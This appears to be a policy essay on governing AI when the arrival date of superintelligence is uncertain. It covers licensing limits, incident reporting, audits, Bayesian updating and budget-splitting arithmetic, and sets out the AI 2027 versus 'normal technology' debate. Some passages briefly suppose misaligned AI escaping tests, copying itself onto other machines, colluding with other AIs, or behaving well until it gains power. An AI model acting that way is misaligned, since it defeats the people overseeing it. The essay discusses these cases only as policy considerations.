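The main objection to building regulatory power early is that a future government could abuse it or the industry could capture it. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove reports. With a licensing law, the government could also have threatened to withhold permission for the company's next model. As for capture, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family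 influenced his decisions on chip exports. Whatever they find, many commerce secretaries will administer a law meant to last twenty years, and some will have conflicts of interest.

But the June episode also weakens the objection. Without a licensing law, officials still blocked a model by stretching an older law. The realistic choice is often between a power with written limits and one without them. Research on terrorism suggests that governments often exceed such limits in a crisis, but they are still worth having. The most useful limits don't depend on anyone's courage. For example, an order to halt a model could lapse after 30 days unless a court or legislature extended it. Another rule could require the agency that tests a model to publish its findings, with secrets removed, even when the official who makes the decision would rather keep them private.

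### Designs for ordinary years

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to reexamine the law, which stays in force if the legislature does nothing. Sunset clauses suit emergency powers, which should end by default. They are a poor fit for testing laboratories and data collection, which could end because a distracted legislature forgot to vote. Many governments do the reverse, funding their experts a few years at a time and leaving emergency powers in place indefinitely.

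Incident reporting lets regulators discover that a rule has stopped working. If half the serious incidents involve systems below the threshold, the threshold is wrong. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump appointed to coordinate federal AI policy, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Lieu's bill would require reports within 15 days, and a legal duty is likely to last longer than an instruction. But people also need to feel safe reporting. American aviation has had a good scheme for this since 1976. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The scheme has lasted fifty years, even as aircraft changed, because it doesn't depend on the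 details of any particular aircraft.

Audits are useful only if the auditor is independent enough to criticize the company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Accounting had the same problem before the collapse of Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI audits probably need similar oversight, and Illinois has until 2028 to arrange it.

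Government reviewers could test models themselves. The proposed American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Its co-sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This prevents a slow review from becoming a ban, but it also means that a Congress that disliked the law could disable it without repealing it, by cutting the agency's staff.

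Reviews with deadlines therefore need stable funding. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, under a law that Congress must renew every five years and has renewed six times. Each renewal is also a chance to revise the agency's targets. Critics complain that an agency paid by an industry will be too friendly to it. That risk would be greater in AI, where a handful of companies would pay most of the fees and the failure of one could leave the agency short of money. It would be safer to use fees for the reviews and public money for the laboratory that decides what to look for.

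### When the predicted disaster doesn't come

All these arrangements need political support, which is easiest to find just after a scare. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the elections of November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A majority would be unlikely to say the same after ten uneventful years.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord is particularly concerned about named dates. Forecasters usually mean a year as the middle of a wide range, but the public tends to treat it as a deadline and may complain if the event hasn't happened by then. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many media outlets presented the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. When the year passes, people may write off everyone who worried about AI, including those who never gave a date. Ord advises against making claims that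 would discredit the whole field if AI took longer.

It is rational to worry somewhat less about a major AI disaster after years without one, and Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much less. Suppose an official thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5% a year, an average of 2.75%. Even if the higher figure is right, there is about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. Ten such years should therefore lower her estimate only to about 2.2% a year.

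| Quiet years | Probability that the higher risk is right | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.75% |
| 10 | 39% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 28% | 1.8% |

Ten quiet years would justify lowering her estimate by about a fifth. A finance ministry looking for savings might cut the budget by far more than that. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although AI would be changing throughout. If the defences kept those years quiet, the case for cutting them is weaker still. After engineers spent years fixing computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the problem had never been real.

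Publishing records does more for a regulator's credibility than issuing louder warnings. If a regulator reports near misses each year, the public can see what its inspectors caught and judge whether the danger is growing. It should also publish its forecasts, admit which ones failed, and relax rules that turn out to be unnecessary. People will be more likely to believe its requests for stricter rules if it has a history of relaxing others.

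## Dividing effort between the interim and an early superintelligence

Officials who spend their budget on rules for the next twenty years have less left to prepare for a superintelligence that might arrive in three. The evidence about which future is coming will probably stay ambiguous until it is too late to prepare, so officials have to divide their effort before they know. So do the charities, researchers and companies that work on AI risk.

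### Planning across a wide range of dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord treats this as a problem of rational choice with high stakes and little information. He expects that many government ministers, on hearing that experts disagree, will plan for whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who changes nothing when told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, because the experts also think it may stay quiet. Ord argues that people who want to wait until the uncertainty clears will be left with only crude and hurried responses.

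Ord's main advice is to hedge against transformative AI arriving early. People are less prepared for it now than they will be later, so work that would help if it came soon deserves somewhat more effort than the probability of early arrival alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this work, but he worries that specialists in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on an early date. He isn't sure, since it is hard to know everything they are working on.

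If superintelligence arrives late, preparing for it will take different work, partly because the world will have changed. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, perhaps after a crash has ruined those that overspent, and China may have invaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's leaders and companies, and be more open to plans that wouldn't work now.

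Extra years also give slow projects time to produce results. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago the researcher Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. A book needs about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so he estimates that a new book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

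These examples make slow projects look better than they typically are, because Ord chose ones that succeeded. The 80% is also too high if a book's influence builds over the ten years after it appears, since transformative AI in year seven would cut off most of that influence. Ord discounts slow projects further because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an extra person working directly on them today adds more. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should choose it about half the time.

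### A choice between two measures

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two measures. Measure D prepares for a decisive moment, for example by rehearsing how officials would halt a dangerous training run. Measure I serves the interim, for example by paying firms to train beginners. The foundation's staff judge that D would do 10 units of good if transformative AI came within five years and 2 otherwise, while I would do 1 and 5. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, then:

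value of D = 10p + 2(1 − p)

value of I = 1p + 5(1 − p)

At Ord's 20%, D scores 3.6 and I scores 4.2, so the foundation should choose I. At 25% both score 4, and above that D scores higher. No forecaster can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 25% chance, so the choice is close.

The choice between the measures depends even more on the values the staff assumed. If D were worth 13 in the early case, the measures would tie at a 20% chance of early arrival. If D were worth 100, because it might prevent human extinction, it would be the better choice at any chance above about 3%. But if D did harm when transformative AI came late, and was worth −2 instead of 2, the chance would have to exceed 44% for D to be the better choice. So people who agree about when transformative AI will arrive can still disagree about which measure to fund.

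So far the foundation has had to put its whole budget into one measure. But the first few inspectors a government hires usually each do more good than the hundredth, which favours splitting the budget. Suppose benefit grows with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of a measure's full benefit. If D and I now stand for the scores above, the best share of the budget for the measure that scores D is D² / (D² + I²).

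| Chance within five years | Score of D | Score of I | Best single measure | Best share for D in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 4.6 | I | 27% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.2 | I | 42% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 | Either | 50% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | D | 80% |

At 20% the best mixture yields 5.5 units, compared with 4.2 for I alone. If the foundation planned for 20% but 50% turned out to be the better estimate, its mixture would still achieve about 92% of the possible benefit.

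The same arithmetic could explain why Ord gives different groups opposite advice. If specialists have already put 80% of their effort into D, their next pound does more than twice as much good in I, whereas a government that has put only 10% of its effort into D would do more than twice as much good by spending its next pound there. Nobody has measured the real shares. Forecasters also disagree about the probability. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for expert-level AI, which Ord cites, implies a chance of at least 50% within five years and would justify spending at least 80% of the money on D.

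Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of choosing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They also don't want governments to restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

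*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to that essay, objects that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a situation were safe. It recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as speculative because they could not yet be sure the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof. A foundation that refuses to name a probability still implies one, because given its staff's values, choosing I over D makes sense only if the chance of early arrival is below 25%.

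But Narayanan and Kapoor's test is still useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, because people can often agree on whether a measure would do harm in the wrong future without agreeing on which future is more likely. Measure D, for example, passes the test if it is worth 2 in a late world and fails if it is worth −2.

### Measures that help in both futures

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, set out eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

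In the statement, published in the magazine Asterisk, both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They want frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. They also want governments to build technical expertise and watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself out of public view.

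Government expertise helps whether superintelligence comes early or late, because the same skills apply to different problems. Someone who can test a frontier model can judge whether a company is close to automating its own research and find out why a benefits agency's software refuses valid claims. Incident reports might reveal an agent escaping from a test in 2028 or a fault that recurs in hospitals in 2040. Better cyber defence makes it harder for criminals to steal from a hospital, for spies to steal a model's weights, and for a misaligned system of roughly human ability to copy itself onto other machines.

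Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies, but they still cost money and take staff time. An inspector who spends the week at a hospital can't spend it watching an AI laboratory. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn that even policies both sides support will be very hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage these, there is little hope for more radical ones.

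The statement said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI Futures Project has since brought its forecasts forward. The agreement on policy still holds because it never depended on a date, though it is narrower than it looks. Both groups oppose giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, but the *AI 2027* group thinks that handing over important decisions might make sense once developers can show rigorously that the systems are safe.

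### Measures that suit one future

Some preparations are worth much more if transformative AI comes soon. A treaty between the United States and China would need equipment that lets each side check what the other's data centres are doing. In his Astral Codex Ten post on Plan A, Scott Alexander thinks engineers would need one or two years to prepare it. If superintelligence were three years away, a government that hadn't started work on it would have little time left to negotiate. If superintelligence were twenty years away, engineers could build the equipment later, and today's version would probably be obsolete. Funding a prototype now is still a reasonable hedge because it costs little compared with what it might protect.

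Other measures are worth much only if the interim is long. Someone who starts training in 2027 may not be able to supervise AI in a difficult profession until the late 2030s. Developing a universal flu vaccine or building a new research field can also take ten years. These projects deserve money because they may matter for decades, but their supporters shouldn't present them as preparation for a superintelligence that arrives in 2029.

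A measure that helps if superintelligence arrives soon can do harm if it arrives later. Export controls on advanced chips may help the United States stay ahead for a few years. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which will have had 13 years to improve by 2035. Ord reports that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

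### Where protection in one future does damage in the other

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can remove every conflict between preparations for the two futures. They call the tension "inescapable" because defending against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who use AI for their own ends often means spreading it more widely.

The case for central control is strong if superintelligence is near. Governments can inspect a few developers much more closely than hundreds, and one careless developer could endanger everyone. Supporters of Plan A also fear concentrated power. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo wants a slower decade partly to keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. Alexander expects an uncontrolled race to end in either disaster or permanent rule by a technological oligarchy. If they are right, whoever first controlled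 a superintelligence would be more powerful than any regulator, so an uncontrolled race would not keep power dispersed.

If AI proves normal, no developer gains that kind of power, and the regulator becomes the greater danger. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked who would set Plan A's limit on capabilities, and what would stop them from creating artificial scarcity for private gain. With fewer developers, more products would also rely on the same model, so a single flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Enforcement would also take a lot of money and effort. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear controls have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, even though enriched uranium is much harder to obtain than the techniques for building AI.

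The longer the controls last, the greater the risk that a government will abuse them. Suppose each American presidential election has a 10% chance of producing a government that would abuse its control over chips. There is one election in the next five years, so the risk over that period is 10%. By the end of 2046 there will have been five, and the chance of at least one such government is about 41%. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how a power that is acceptable in a short emergency could fail to be worth the risk over twenty years.

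Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that drastic measures could make a normal future worse. Their argument is much stronger against open-ended licensing than against powers that expire. The AI Futures Project also complains that they attack a position hardly anyone holds, since it doesn't recommend banning open-source AI while leaving the large companies alone.

Resilience has the opposite weakness, since it can limit the damage from many human attackers but may do little against a misaligned superintelligence. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is usually enough against everyone else but useless against Mossad. Ordinary security also assumes that defenders know which of their tools they can trust. If the attacking and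 defending AI systems were both misaligned, they might make a deal with each other. Toner accepts a similar limit to her own proposal, noting that people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about controlling misaligned AI. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones, and they think hardened infrastructure would stop a misaligned system as well as a criminal. These safeguards should catch a system that misunderstands its instructions. They seem less likely to catch one that behaves well until it has power, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to solve. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls can work while AI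 is close to human level, and values the extra time they would provide. Both groups could therefore support much the same defences in a long interim. But a country that had spent twenty years stopping hackers might wrongly think it was ready for superintelligence.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* says they prevent concentrations of power but require strong defences against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote competition and open releases while preparing to change course, but admit this might make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures Project doubts that wide distribution makes a rapid response easier. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

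Changing course is especially difficult here because an open release is permanent and governments seldom give up emergency powers quickly. Some measures would give officials information without much power. For example, a confidential register of the largest chip clusters would show them where to send inspectors if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but would not let them decide who could buy chips. A later government could still misuse the register, so the law should limit who can see it and for what purpose.

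### Signals that should move money

A signal is useful only if it would differ between the two futures. Most benchmark scores don't help, because both groups agreed in 2025 that AI would probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. AI's failures at everyday tasks are also uninformative for now, since neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. But the *AI 2027* group expected such failures to disappear by about 2035, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. If they are still common in the late 2030s, planners should move effort towards the interim.

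Automated AI research is a better signal for the next few years. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes looking for evidence that systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up therefore justifies moving some effort towards preparing for an early superintelligence, but less than if people no longer directed the work. If shortages of computing power, energy or data held progress back for several years, effort should move towards the interim.

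Economic signals are easier to see but may come too late. One sceptic among Astral Codex Ten's readers promised to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. Under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it doubles in one. The sceptic's growth threshold would therefore give some warning. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes. Only people with access to the laboratories would notice, which is a strong reason to pay for inspectors before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

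Adoption figures need similar care. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor look at intensity of use. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. For the interim, the most useful figure would be the share of consequential decisions that AI makes without review. Rapid growth in that share would justify more spending on safeguards for delegating decisions to AI, even if superintelligence looked no closer.

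Before any of these signals appears, funders should decide how they will respond to it. In the foundation's example, raising the chance of early arrival from 20% to 25% moves only 8% of the budget. A written rule like this would discourage staff from moving the whole budget in the week after a frightening announcement, and from cutting the emergency work to nothing after three quiet years.
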